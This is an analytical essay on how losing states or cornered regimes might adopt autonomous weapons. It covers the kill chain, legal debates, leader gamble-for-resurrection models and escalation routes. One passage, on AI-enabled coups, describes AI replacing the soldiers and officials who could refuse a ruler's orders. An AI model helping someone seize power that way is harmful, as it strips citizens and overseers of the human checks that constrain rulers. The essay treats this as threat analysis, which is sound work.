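# Autonomous weapons used by a losing state or cornered regime: escalation risks and the case for restrictions

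## The basic terms: autonomous weapons, losing states and cornered regimes

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Landmines are a crude example, and warships have carried automatic guns to defend against incoming missiles since 1980. Drones with cameras and recognition software have since brought autonomous weapons to ordinary battlefields, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to restrict them. A government that is losing a war, or whose rulers fear prison or death, may hand lethal decisions to machines sooner than a secure government would, and with fewer safeguards. This could widen the war or cause the government to lose control of it.

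### One drone, from launch to strike

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area looking for targets, such as armoured vehicles on a front line. Before it takes off, people have decided that armoured vehicles are worth attacking, marked a search area on the map, set a time limit and loaded a target profile, the description that the software compares with the camera's images. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the same narrowing through NATO's procedure for planned strikes. Planners reduce a pool of candidates to an approved list, and the crew must then confirm that the object in front of them is on it. Sari expects machines to take over only this last step for the foreseeable future, while people continue to choose the category of target.

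The drone now searches by flying a pattern over the box while software picks out objects in the picture. In the identification stage, the software scores how closely each object matches the profile. If a score passes a threshold, the drone either sends the picture to an operator and waits, or commits to the attack by itself. Then it dives, and software steers the last stretch to the target, often after jamming has cut the radio link. This last stage is called terminal guidance. The American military calls the whole sequence "detect-to-engage", or the kill chain. According to CNAS (2021), weapons first automated single parts of the sequence, such as tracking or homing, before the military fielded ones that combined them all.

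A person can keep control of almost any of these steps. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that on earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, the operator flew the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone had terminal guidance, but it was not used as an autonomous weapon, because a person had picked the target. At the other extreme, the only human control left after launch is the limits on area, time and target profile.

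How accurately a drone identifies targets depends heavily on where it is used. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the open sky, where there is little to confuse a sensor, with a street in a war-torn city, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Suppose the software recognises nine in ten armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for an armoured one. Over open country with ten of each, it finds nine armoured vehicles and usually makes no false matches. Over a town with ten armoured vehicles and a thousand civilian ones, it still finds nine but also makes about ten false matches, so more than half of the vehicles it identifies as targets are civilian.

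### Approving an attack, stopping it, or neither

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) sets out the usual scheme for sorting weapons by human involvement, which comes from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target and approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The US definition of an autonomous weapon covers the second and third arrangements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a clause in it that expressly includes systems that operators can override.

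Older weapons sit all along this scale. Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in 1980, usually belongs in the middle. Its crew can set it to find and shoot at missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting to give approval. A missile at six times the speed of sound covers about two kilometres a second, so a crew that sees it at twenty kilometres has about ten seconds. A right to override is of little use in that time, and Leys points to American Patriot air-defence batteries, which fired on friendly forces in the Iraq War and whose operators had been trained to trust the software. Mines belong at the far end. A pressure mine explodes when enough weight presses on it. The American CAPTOR sea mine was more selective, waiting underwater for the sonar signature of an enemy ship, and the Israeli Harpy drone of the early 1990s searched for radar transmitters to attack.

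Weapons with no human in the loop are not new, but they can now attack new kinds of targets in new places. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them as currently used mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision, and warns that armed forces are loosening those limits. Software that only recommends targets does not count as an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision, though a person who approves every recommendation at a glance contributes little to that decision.

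The same drone can also operate at different levels of autonomy without any change to its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out an entire attack alone, but its users have operated it with a person making the final decision. An order or a setting keeps such a drone from attacking on its own. An earlier US Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2023, included a rule that an unmanned weapon designed to await a human choice must not pick new targets on its own if it lost its radio link. An army that faced heavy jamming and was short of trained pilots would find that rule a daily hindrance and could drop it within hours.

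This is why it matters whether a definition refers to what a weapon can do or to how people use it. States chose the first approach in September 2026. Hours before they adopted an agreed description, the chair of the talks said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the key words were "is capable of". The chair also explained that a weapon is autonomous if it picks its own targets within a class, but not if people have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. This distinction quickly blurs in practice. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether anyone has chosen those tanks.

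### The law and the treaty forum

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war and binds both sides, regardless of who started the war or who is losing it. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. Sari argues that when a drone finds its own targets, the duty to verify cannot end at launch, because nobody can weigh the harm around a tank before knowing which tank it is. Sari reads the ICRC as holding that the operator must complete verification before launch. If both are right, a weapon that searches for a broad class of targets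 in a busy area is very hard to use lawfully.

The main forum for new rules on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026). It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its Group of Governmental Experts, in which states draft and debate these rules, finished a report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of moving on to a binding treaty.

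Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats deliberately left loose because the right level varies with the setting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, was more concrete and would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. These limits roughly match the box, clock and profile of the drone above.

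Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for keeping people in the decision, but his evidence is an attack he authorised himself in 2009 that wounded two Rangers. The information from radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all supported the attack. He grants that software flagging contradictions might have helped. The story supports giving soldiers better information at least as well as it supports keeping machines from deciding. But it does show that a commander, unlike a drone, can take responsibility, as Ramos did when he reported at once that the decision was his.

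### Losing a war and being cornered

A losing state expects that if it keeps fighting the same way, the war will end on terms it cannot accept. The definition depends on what the state expects, because a state can hold a lot of enemy territory and still be running out of soldiers. A cornered regime is a group of rulers who expect to lose their power, freedom or lives if events continue as they are.

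A losing state often has a cornered regime, as in Berlin in April 1945, but a government can survive losing a war. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited a war in Afghanistan that the Soviet army was not winning, withdrew the last troops in February 1989 and stayed in office for nearly three more years. A regime can also be cornered in peacetime. Romania was at peace in December 1989 when Nicolae Ceaușescu's troops fired on protesters in Timișoara. Within days the army changed sides, and a firing squad shot Ceaușescu on Christmas Day.

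Their reasons for wanting autonomous weapons differ too. A losing state wants results at the front despite jamming and a shortage of people. A cornered regime may care more about obedience, since a drone will not join the protesters. Leys cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the argument that autocrats who fear a revolt or a coup may prefer such weapons for that reason, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, for the claim that Soviet planners thought along these lines. Both are claims about motives, one of them from a former official of a rival state, and both overlook the technicians who still have to launch, load and repair the drones and who can change sides.

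International humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, and a cornered regime that shoots at unarmed demonstrators is usually not in one. Human rights law governs its conduct instead. Human Rights Watch reports that in the final bargaining, negotiators narrowed the scope of the September 2026 text from all international law to humanitarian law alone. Even a strong treaty with that scope might not have applied to the shooting of demonstrators in Timișoara.

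A leader in either position may attempt a gamble for resurrection, a risky move by someone who is likely to fall anyway and so gains from even a small chance of rescue. Political scientists have developed this idea in formal models.

### Three routes to a wider war

Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses a step that makes the war more intense or brings in new places, targets or parties. For example, a losing government escalates deliberately if it starts attacking a neutral neighbour's ports because its enemy's ammunition arrives there.

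Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on its opponent. Suppose it sends radar-hunting drones against air defences, and some of the radars also serve the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy mistakes the raid for the start of a nuclear strike and readies its own missiles.

Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish jet, and Moscow blaming a fault in the targeting software. Outsiders cannot check this explanation. It could still calm the crisis, since Turkey's allies can accept it and decline to fight, but a government that meant to shoot could also use it to avoid blame.

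An autonomous weapon can cause an accident without malfunctioning. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships and then loses its communications satellites. A ceasefire comes two weeks later, but one submarine is out of contact and sinks a cruiser, and China walks out of the talks. The submarine followed its orders. The problem was pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates or machines in advance to use force without a fresh order. These scenarios are invented, so they help show how a mechanism might work but provide no evidence of how often it would.

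### The chain of claims

The case for worrying about desperate governments in particular rests on four claims: defeat makes leaders more willing to take risks, autonomous weapons are a risk they are able to take, using these weapons widens the war or lets it get out of control, and restrictions agreed beforehand would help. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all four together about a 24 per cent chance, so it is worth examining each claim separately.

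The evidence on whether losing leaders gamble comes from formal theory and the record of past wars. Theory can show when a gamble makes sense for a leader, but only the record can show how often leaders gamble or settle, as Gorbachev did.

Observing current wars is most useful for the second question, which is whether losing makes a government use autonomous weapons earlier or with less restraint than it otherwise would. The history of losing states that had poison gas or other forbidden weapons available also helps. Finding autonomous drones in a losing army is not enough to show that losing has this effect, because winning armies want them too.

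Evidence for the third claim is harder to observe. The ICRC (2021) listed "dangers of conflict escalation" among the risks of these weapons but did not measure them. Researchers rely on wargames, simulations with AI systems and survey experiments, whose participants do not risk losing a country. They also draw on accidents with older systems such as Patriot.

The evidence for the fourth claim comes from the fates of earlier arms treaties and the documents of the CCW talks, which show what governments will sign in peacetime but much less about what they will do when losing. The fourth claim is also hard to reconcile with the first, because a leader desperate enough to gamble on the war may also gamble on breaking a treaty. For a restriction to hold at that point, it has to depend on something other than the leader's willingness to obey it, such as the supply of parts or the officers who would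 carry out the order.

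## Why leaders facing defeat take larger risks

A leader who will probably be removed from power if a war ends as things stand has little to lose by trying something reckless. Political scientists explain this in several ways and disagree about which leaders would gamble and what would stop them. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) gives the most exact account. The leaders in its model are not unusually drawn to risk, and they know how the war is going. They gamble because of how their supporters decide whether to keep them in power.

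### A leader who cares only about office

Goemans and Fey describe the end of a war with a single number, x, which runs from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory. The leader answers to a group of n people, the selectorate. In a democracy these might be voters, in a dictatorship generals and party bosses. Each of them backs the leader with probability s(x), which rises as the outcome improves, and the leader survives if at least half of them do. Keeping office is worth 1, losing it is worth 0, and the leader cares about nothing else. The value of an outcome is therefore just the leader's chance of surviving it:

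u(x) = Φ[√n(s(x) − 1/2)]

Here u(x) is the chance of survival, and s(x) − 1/2 is how far expected support is above or below half. The factor √n accounts for the size of the group, because an unpopular leader might get three votes out of five by luck but is very unlikely to get a hundred out of two hundred that way. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in the brackets into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, minus 2 becomes about 2 per cent and plus 2 becomes about 98 per cent.

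The leader's chance of survival, plotted against x, forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On the lower bend, a step up in x raises the chance of survival more than an equal step down lowers it, so the leader is risk-seeking and prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. On the upper bend, the step down lowers the chance more than the step up raises it, so the leader is risk-averse.

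With n = 200, a value Goemans and Fey use in their own graphs, and s(x) = x, an outcome of 0.40 gives each supporter a 40 per cent chance of backing the leader. The leader's chance of survival is then Φ(√200 × (0.40 − 0.50)) = Φ(−1.41), or about 8 per cent. An even gamble between 0.30 and 0.50 has the same average outcome of 0.40, but it raises the chance of survival to about 25 per cent, because the leader survives an outcome of 0.50 half the time and an outcome of 0.30 almost never. The table compares this gamble with three others.

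| Outcome without a gamble | Chance of survival | Gamble | Chance of survival with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8% | even chance of 0.30 or 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 8% | even chance of 0.10 or 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 8% | 65% chance of 0.61, otherwise total defeat | 62% |
| 0.60 | 92% | even chance of 0.50 or 0.70 | 75% |

In the second row, failure is far worse for the country and the average outcome drops to 0.30, but the leader's chances stay the same because an outcome of 0.30 would have ended the leader's career anyway. If the leader could choose any gamble with an average outcome of 0.40, the third row would be the best choice, though it risks the whole country for a modest win. The last row shows the first gamble from the opponent's side, where a leader who was winning by 0.60 to 0.40 is now exposed to the risk of the losing leader's gamble.

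Goemans and Fey mention a new weapon as one way to create such a gamble. Suppose, in an example that is not theirs, that the losing leader can field an untested autonomous weapon. If it works, enemy jamming no longer matters and the front holds at 0.50. If it fails, it attacks the leader's own columns or shoots down a neighbour's airliner, and the war ends at 0.30. Given the same test report, the leader at 0.40 fields the weapon and the leader at 0.60 sends it back for more tests.

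The formula is a rough approximation, and it understates the effect. Near an even split, the actual spread of the vote is about half of what the formula assumes. With the correct value, the leader at 0.40 survives about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the even gamble still raises this to about 25 per cent. The size of the selectorate matters more. With n = 20, the leader at 0.40 has a 33 per cent chance of surviving, and the same gamble raises it only to 34 per cent. A ruler who answers to a small circle would then have much less reason to gamble than one who answers to hundreds. This assumes that supporters decide independently, which may not hold in a junta, where members watch each other closely.

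The opponent could prevent the gamble by offering better terms. A settlement at 0.45 would give the losing leader the same 25 per cent chance of survival as the even gamble, and one at about 0.52 would match the best gamble in the table. In the model, the winning side offers such terms only if the losing leader's supporters are easier to satisfy than its own. Suppose the losing leader needs two-thirds of the stakes for an even chance of survival and the winning leader needs half. No division gives both leaders an even chance, so the winner makes an offer that the loser is sure to refuse, and the loser gambles. If the losing leader needed only 40 per cent, some divisions would give both leaders at least an even chance, and they could reach a deal.

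### Germany's submarine decision of 1917

On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey apply their model to this decision. The German leadership had concluded as early as November 1914 that it could not beat Britain, France and Russia while they remained allied, and by the end of 1916, after the failure at Verdun, it expected to run out of strength within a year.

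Germany already had submarines when it gambled on unrestricted warfare, which meant sinking ships in a declared zone without warning, including neutral ones. The older rules had required a crew to stop a merchant ship, inspect it and see the people on board to safety before sinking it. Germany's gamble removed a check on targets, so the closest parallel today is an army that starts letting its existing drones attack without human approval.

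Germany's rulers also needed a profitable peace. The landowners, industrialists and officers who ran the empire refused to share power with the workers, so annexed land and war indemnities were the only reward they could offer for years of sacrifice. They expected a peace without gains to bring down the monarchy, so in the model's terms they needed the larger share of the stakes to survive. British leaders could offer the vote instead, and a 1918 law more than doubled the electorate.

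British leaders knew about the submarine threat but did not offer Germany concessions to avert it. On 19 December 1916 the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the House of Commons that peace required "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee was the removal of the Prussian military caste, whose members would have had to accept the terms.

Germany's leaders discussed the risks openly among themselves before they began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing bet. Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting with the navy on 8 January by saying, "We count upon war with America". When the chancellor asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where he expected Germany to be in the autumn without the submarines. General Ludendorff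 did not expect to defeat Britain outright and hoped only for a shipping shortage bad enough to produce "a sensible peace". The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

Goemans and Fey reject the idea that Germany was trying to signal its resolve, because it had started submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so the British could have learned little from a third. Overconfidence is harder to rule out. In December 1916 the head of the naval staff, Admiral Holtzendorff, had promised in a memorandum that Britain would give in within five months. Anyone who believed him would have expected the submarines to improve Germany's outcome, and could have supported the campaign without any taste for risk. Ludendorff's doubts suggest that the army's leaders wanted the campaign without fully believing the forecast.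 Goemans and Fey also chose the case because the gamble was so decisive, and they acknowledge that it cannot replace a test across many wars. Leaders who turned down a similar gamble leave much less evidence in the historical record.

### Hidden information, punishment and blame

Everyone in Goemans and Fey's model knows how the war is going. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) assume instead that the leader knows far more than the public. Citizens cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision when it began, so they judge the leader by how it turned out. This discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also prolongs some bad ones, because a leader who stops fighting loses office immediately, even when well-informed citizens would want to stop. If the public's lack of information is the main cause, honest reporting from the front should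 help. It would change nothing in Goemans and Fey's model, because even fully informed supporters cannot promise not to punish a leader who accepts a bad peace.

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, distinguishes three fates for leaders: staying in power, losing it without further punishment, and losing it and also being exiled, imprisoned or killed. Leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither full democracies nor full dictatorships, tend to suffer the third fate whether they lose moderately or disastrously, so accepting a moderate defeat does not protect them. Goemans finds that wars with a losing mixed regime last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

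It can be hard to say which regimes are mixed. An article in Small Wars Journal applies the theory to Russia's war in Ukraine, but Timothy Frye, a specialist on Russian politics, calls the Russian government a "personalist autocracy", meaning that one man holds power. The theory's prediction for Russia depends on whether its government is classified as mixed or personalist.

Responsibility for a war is another sign that a leader is likely to take large risks, and outsiders can observe it. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011) treats leaders who were in charge when a war between states began as culpable for it. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) applies the idea to government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars from 1980 to 2010. Leaders count as responsible if they held power when the war began or had political or family ties to the person who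 did. A later summary, *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok, 2015), reports that responsible leaders who fought badly were 65 to 96 per cent more likely to be punished than other leaders. They were 69 per cent less likely to make concessions, and about four times as likely to end the war in either major victory or total defeat. One would expect these extreme outcomes from leaders who keep taking larger risks.

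Prorok's main case is Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola through failed peace efforts in 1989, 1991 and 1994. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and his successors signed a ceasefire within six weeks. UNITA was also close to collapse by then, so the change of leader may not have been the only reason for the ceasefire.

Psychologists would expect even a leader with nothing personal at stake to gamble when facing defeat. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. But 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average. Prospect theory generalises from such results that people avoid risk when they see themselves as gaining and seek it when they see themselves as losing. To apply the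 theory to wars, scholars need to know what a leader counts as a loss, and Goemans and Fey point out that they have struggled to fix this reference point in advance. Without a fixed reference point, the theory can account for almost any decision. In 1917, for example, a German leader might have measured a peace offer against the borders of 1914, the territory the army then held, or the annexations he had promised.

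Prospect theory predicts that a ruler whose country is losing ground but whose office is safe will gamble, whereas Goemans and Fey expect such a ruler not to be eager to. No study cited here settles the question.

This evidence also doesn't show directly that leaders facing defeat turn to autonomous weapons. Goemans and Prorok measured how long leaders fought, how the wars ended and whether leaders conceded anything, but not which weapons they chose. A leader can refuse to make peace and still fight cautiously, so the inference that a leader who fights on will also hand decisions to untested machines rests on the logic of the models and a few cases such as the submarines.

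### What autonomous weapons add to the gamble

The models predict a difference between desperate and secure leaders only for options that widen the range of outcomes or carry a risk a secure leader would refuse. Many autonomous weapons would do neither. If software only helps a drone hit more of the tanks it dives at, every army wants it, and the winning side may get it first because it has more money.

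Making many small attacks usually narrows the range of likely outcomes. Suppose an army launches a thousand drones, each with an independent, even chance of success. About nineteen times in twenty, between 470 and 530 of them will succeed. But if they all run the same software and the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, nearly all of them may fail on the same day. Releasing the same new program across a whole front is therefore a much bigger gamble than it would seem from the size of each drone.

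Autonomous weapons can also let a losing leader keep gambling for longer. Military gambles usually use up soldiers. Goemans and Fey describe how Germany followed its failed offensive of March 1918 with four more and wasted trained assault troops it could not replace. Leaders who run out of such troops may have to make peace even if they would rather fight on. If machines replace some of the soldiers, the supply of motors, batteries and chips limits further attempts instead, and a losing state may find these easier to buy abroad than recruits.

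Jamming and a shortage of soldiers, both of which Ukraine's forces face, give a losing army reasons to want autonomous drones. But nobody can call back a drone that has lost its radio link. A government that is narrowly losing might accept that risk in an attack on an isolated airfield but not in one near a neutral country's border. A government that expects to fall next month has less reason to treat the two attacks differently, because it won't be in power to deal with most of the diplomatic damage.

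### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Germany's last gamble of the First World War failed because naval crews refused to take part. In late October 1918, with armistice talks under way, the admirals ordered the fleet out for a final battle against the British. Stokers on some battleships put out the boiler fires. The mutiny spread to Kiel and became a revolution, and within two weeks the Kaiser had lost his throne.

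Autonomous weapons appeal to a cornered regime because they remove some of the people who could refuse its orders or turn against it. The Romanian army, for example, changed sides in 1989. In Petrograd, then the Russian capital, soldiers of the Volinsky regiment fired into a crowd on 11 March 1917 and mutinied the next morning. Most of the garrison joined them within two days, and the tsar abdicated on 15 March. In Moscow in August 1991, commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed within three days.

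A single refusal rarely stops a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead the Chinese 38th Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him and later imprisoned him, and in June the army cleared the streets with heavy loss of life. In 1917, by contrast, the tsar faced refusals that spread. A soldier who doubts an order looks at what the rest of the unit is doing, and each refusal makes the next one safer. Drones would not add to the refusals, so a regime that replaced even a third of its riot troops with them might stop a mutiny from growing.

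Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extend the argument to the rest of the state. They write that even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. They worry about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use it for a coup, even in established democracies. A drone that picks out human figures in a square can do far less than such AI. It replaces the person who pulls the trigger, but the regime still needs people to run the prisons, collect taxes and keep the power on. General strikes have helped bring down rulers whose troops were still obeying orders.

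The regime also still depends on the technicians who keep the drones working. Like the stokers of 1918, they work far from the guns but can stop them from firing. The regime needs far fewer technicians than soldiers, so it could recruit a few hundred from loyal families, pay them well and watch them closely, which is impossible with a conscript army. But each technician would then matter more, because an engineer who deserts may take the passwords and do far more damage than a deserting rifleman.

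A regime that replaces people with software must also trust the software. As a reader commented under *AI-enabled coups*, someone who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use humans to keep the AI in check at the same time. Today's drones pose a more ordinary danger, since the foreign manufacturer may be able to switch them off or the opposition may get into the control system.

Generals' fear of punishment makes it harder for the ruler to learn about these problems. *Rulers and Generals* models generals who expect severe punishment if the ruler dismisses them. In some of the model's equilibria, they ignore what they know about whether conditions in the war favour a move, because the ruler will judge their competence by the result. An officer in that position might deploy a weapon that failed its tests, or hold back one that passed. Applying this to autonomous weapons is an extrapolation,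 but it suggests that the governments with the most reason to take risks may also know the least about their chances of success.

### Losing leaders who settle

The desire to survive also makes leaders stop fighting. The following three leaders had much to fear from defeat but came to fear further fighting more. Emperor Hirohito called for an end to Japanese resistance in August 1945, partly to save the imperial house, and stayed on the throne until 1989. Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, which he compared to drinking poison, and stayed in power until his death the next year. Saddam Hussein accepted humiliating terms after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, partly because he needed his remaining forces to put down a revolt at home, and ruled for another twelve years.

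Many autocrats have less to fear from losing a war than the idea of a cornered regime suggests. *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure* (Croco and Weeks 2016) separates leaders by whether they were to blame for entering the war and whether domestic institutions made them easy to remove. The war's outcome affected how long blameworthy leaders stayed in office in democracies and in autocracies where leaders were easy to remove. It did not affect the tenure of well-protected autocrats, whether or not they were to blame. *An End to the War Doesn't Mean the End of Putin* (MacKinnon 2023) applies the finding to Russia and quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former CIA analyst, who says war can protect a ruler from coups because the elite must "hang together or hang separately".

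If this is right, a dictator with a firm grip on the security services has little reason to gamble on untested weapons when a war abroad goes badly. The greater risk comes from leaders whose generals or party can remove them. But average survival rates only partly predict how leaders behave. Even if nine in ten dictators survive losing a war, a dictator may still worry constantly about being the tenth, and the nine may have survived because of brutal measures they took at the time.

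A threatened leader can also let somebody else take the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers. They suggest that a new minister lets the leader concede without suffering the full political consequences, though they tested only the length of the war, not what happened to the leader afterwards. In other cases, the leader's supporters act first and replace the leader with someone who can make peace. None of these studies measures what share of losing leaders take a large gamble when one is available, but they suggest that many do not.

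### Safe exits and peace terms

If leaders take larger risks because they fear punishment, outsiders can reduce that risk-taking by making defeat less dangerous for them. Prorok advises mediators to address the personal safety of leaders responsible for the war alongside the political issues, because negotiating is risky for those leaders. Where this fails, the best moment for talks may come after a change of leadership. Prorok cites Colombia, where peace talks with the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after two leaders who were not responsible for the war had taken over.

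The worked example gives a rough idea of how much an exit would have to be worth for a leader to settle. Suppose the leader at 0.40 can settle now and retire safely abroad if the supporters then vote for removal. Settling beats the even gamble if retirement is worth only about a fifth as much to the leader as staying in office, but to beat the best gamble in the table, retirement must be worth nearly three-fifths as much.

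These figures assume that the offer lapses if the leader gambles. If the villa abroad is still available after a failed gamble, the leader can try the weapon first and retire later. The offer then deters the gamble only if retirement is at least as attractive as power. A mediator would therefore want to make the offer conditional on specific conduct, such as keeping a person involved in the decision to attack or keeping drones away from a neutral border, and would need a way to verify compliance.

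Leaders also have reason to doubt such offers. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in August 2003, with rebels in the capital, and went into exile in Nigeria. In 2006 Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison for his part in the war in Sierra Leone. His victims had a right to a trial, but any ruler who now receives a similar promise knows from Taylor's case that a new government or a court may not honor a mediator's promise.

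Even if the promise holds, it has drawbacks. In Downs and Rocke's analysis, the threat of removal deters leaders from reckless wars, so a reliable exit for losers makes starting one less risky for them. Terms that leave the loser with more territory or an intact army also require the winner to make concessions. In December 1916 the British government considered what it would have to concede and chose to risk the submarine attacks instead. A government facing an enemy with untested autonomous weapons could make the same choice, particularly if it expected most of the damage to fall on neutral countries.

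## How autonomous weapons could widen a war or escape control

A government can choose to give up control of an autonomous weapon by authorising attacks in advance, for instance by setting drones to keep hunting for targets after jamming cuts their radio link. It can also lose control through a failure, as when the software mistakes a neutral country's fuel lorry for an enemy one or a hacker takes over the drone. The lorry's owner cannot tell these cases apart, but the difference matters to the government that launched the drone. It can reverse its choice with a new order, at least for drones that have not yet taken off, while a fault keeps causing harm until somebody finds it.

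Deliberate escalation and accidents often lead to each other. A commander who stops requiring human approval also removes the person who might have noticed the software's mistakes. James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes similar chains of events between nuclear powers. A leader who believes a false alarm and orders a strike is escalating deliberately in response to an accident.

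The argument that autonomous weapons could start such chains of events rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because militaries have so little experience with it. Wargames can test some of the steps in these chains.

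### How errors add up

If one in every 1,000 attacks by an army's weapons is a wrong strike, an army that carries out 20 attacks a day will make one every 50 days. At 5,000 attacks a day, it will make five daily. Most would hurt local civilians or the army's own troops without widening the war. The last column of the table assumes that one wrong strike in 1,000 hits something that could bring another country into the war, such as an airliner or a neutral ship. All the rates are invented for illustration.

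| Attacks per day | Wrong strikes per 1,000 attacks | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes that could bring in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | one every 50 days | one every 137 years |
| 5,000 | 1 | five a day | one every 200 days |
| 5,000 | 3 | fifteen a day | one every 67 days |

The third row shows what might happen if a losing army skips some of its testing and the error rate triples. Some machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. But a drone with half a soldier's error rate still causes more wrong strikes if it lets the army attack ten times as often.

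The averages also don't show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Drones that share software can fail together, so an average of five errors a day could mean none for 199 days and then a thousand in one afternoon. A neighbouring state that might accept an apology for one stray drone would be unlikely to accept one for a thousand.

The physical damage from autonomous weapons has limits. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a weapon out of control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They judge autonomous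 weapons unlikely to cause one in the near term, given their cost and limits on production, and consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous.

However, a stray weapon that kills only a few people may still start a large war. The assassin in Sarajevo in June 1914 killed two people, and the crisis that followed led to the First World War.

### No time to reconsider

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) mentions other false alarms from the period, including some caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds or training tapes fed into the warning system. People had time to check the alarms because bombers took hours to arrive and missiles took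 10 to 30 minutes.

Altmann and Sauer worry that if two swarms of armed drones faced each other in a crisis, people would have no time to catch a mistake. One side's software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Because a swarm that waits may be destroyed, that side's swarm would attack within a fraction of a second. The other swarm, now under a real attack, would fire back. By the time the two governments heard about it, their officers would already be reporting a battle, and each government would choose its next step believing that the other had started it.

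Keeping a person in charge of the final decision only partly solves this. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which some participants monitored a system alone and others used a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer in Petrov's position may not question an alarm if the software has been right a thousand times before.

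But faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide, as Horowitz argues, because software can recognise a missile launch sooner. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and the software confirms the launch in one minute rather than six, the leader gains five minutes.

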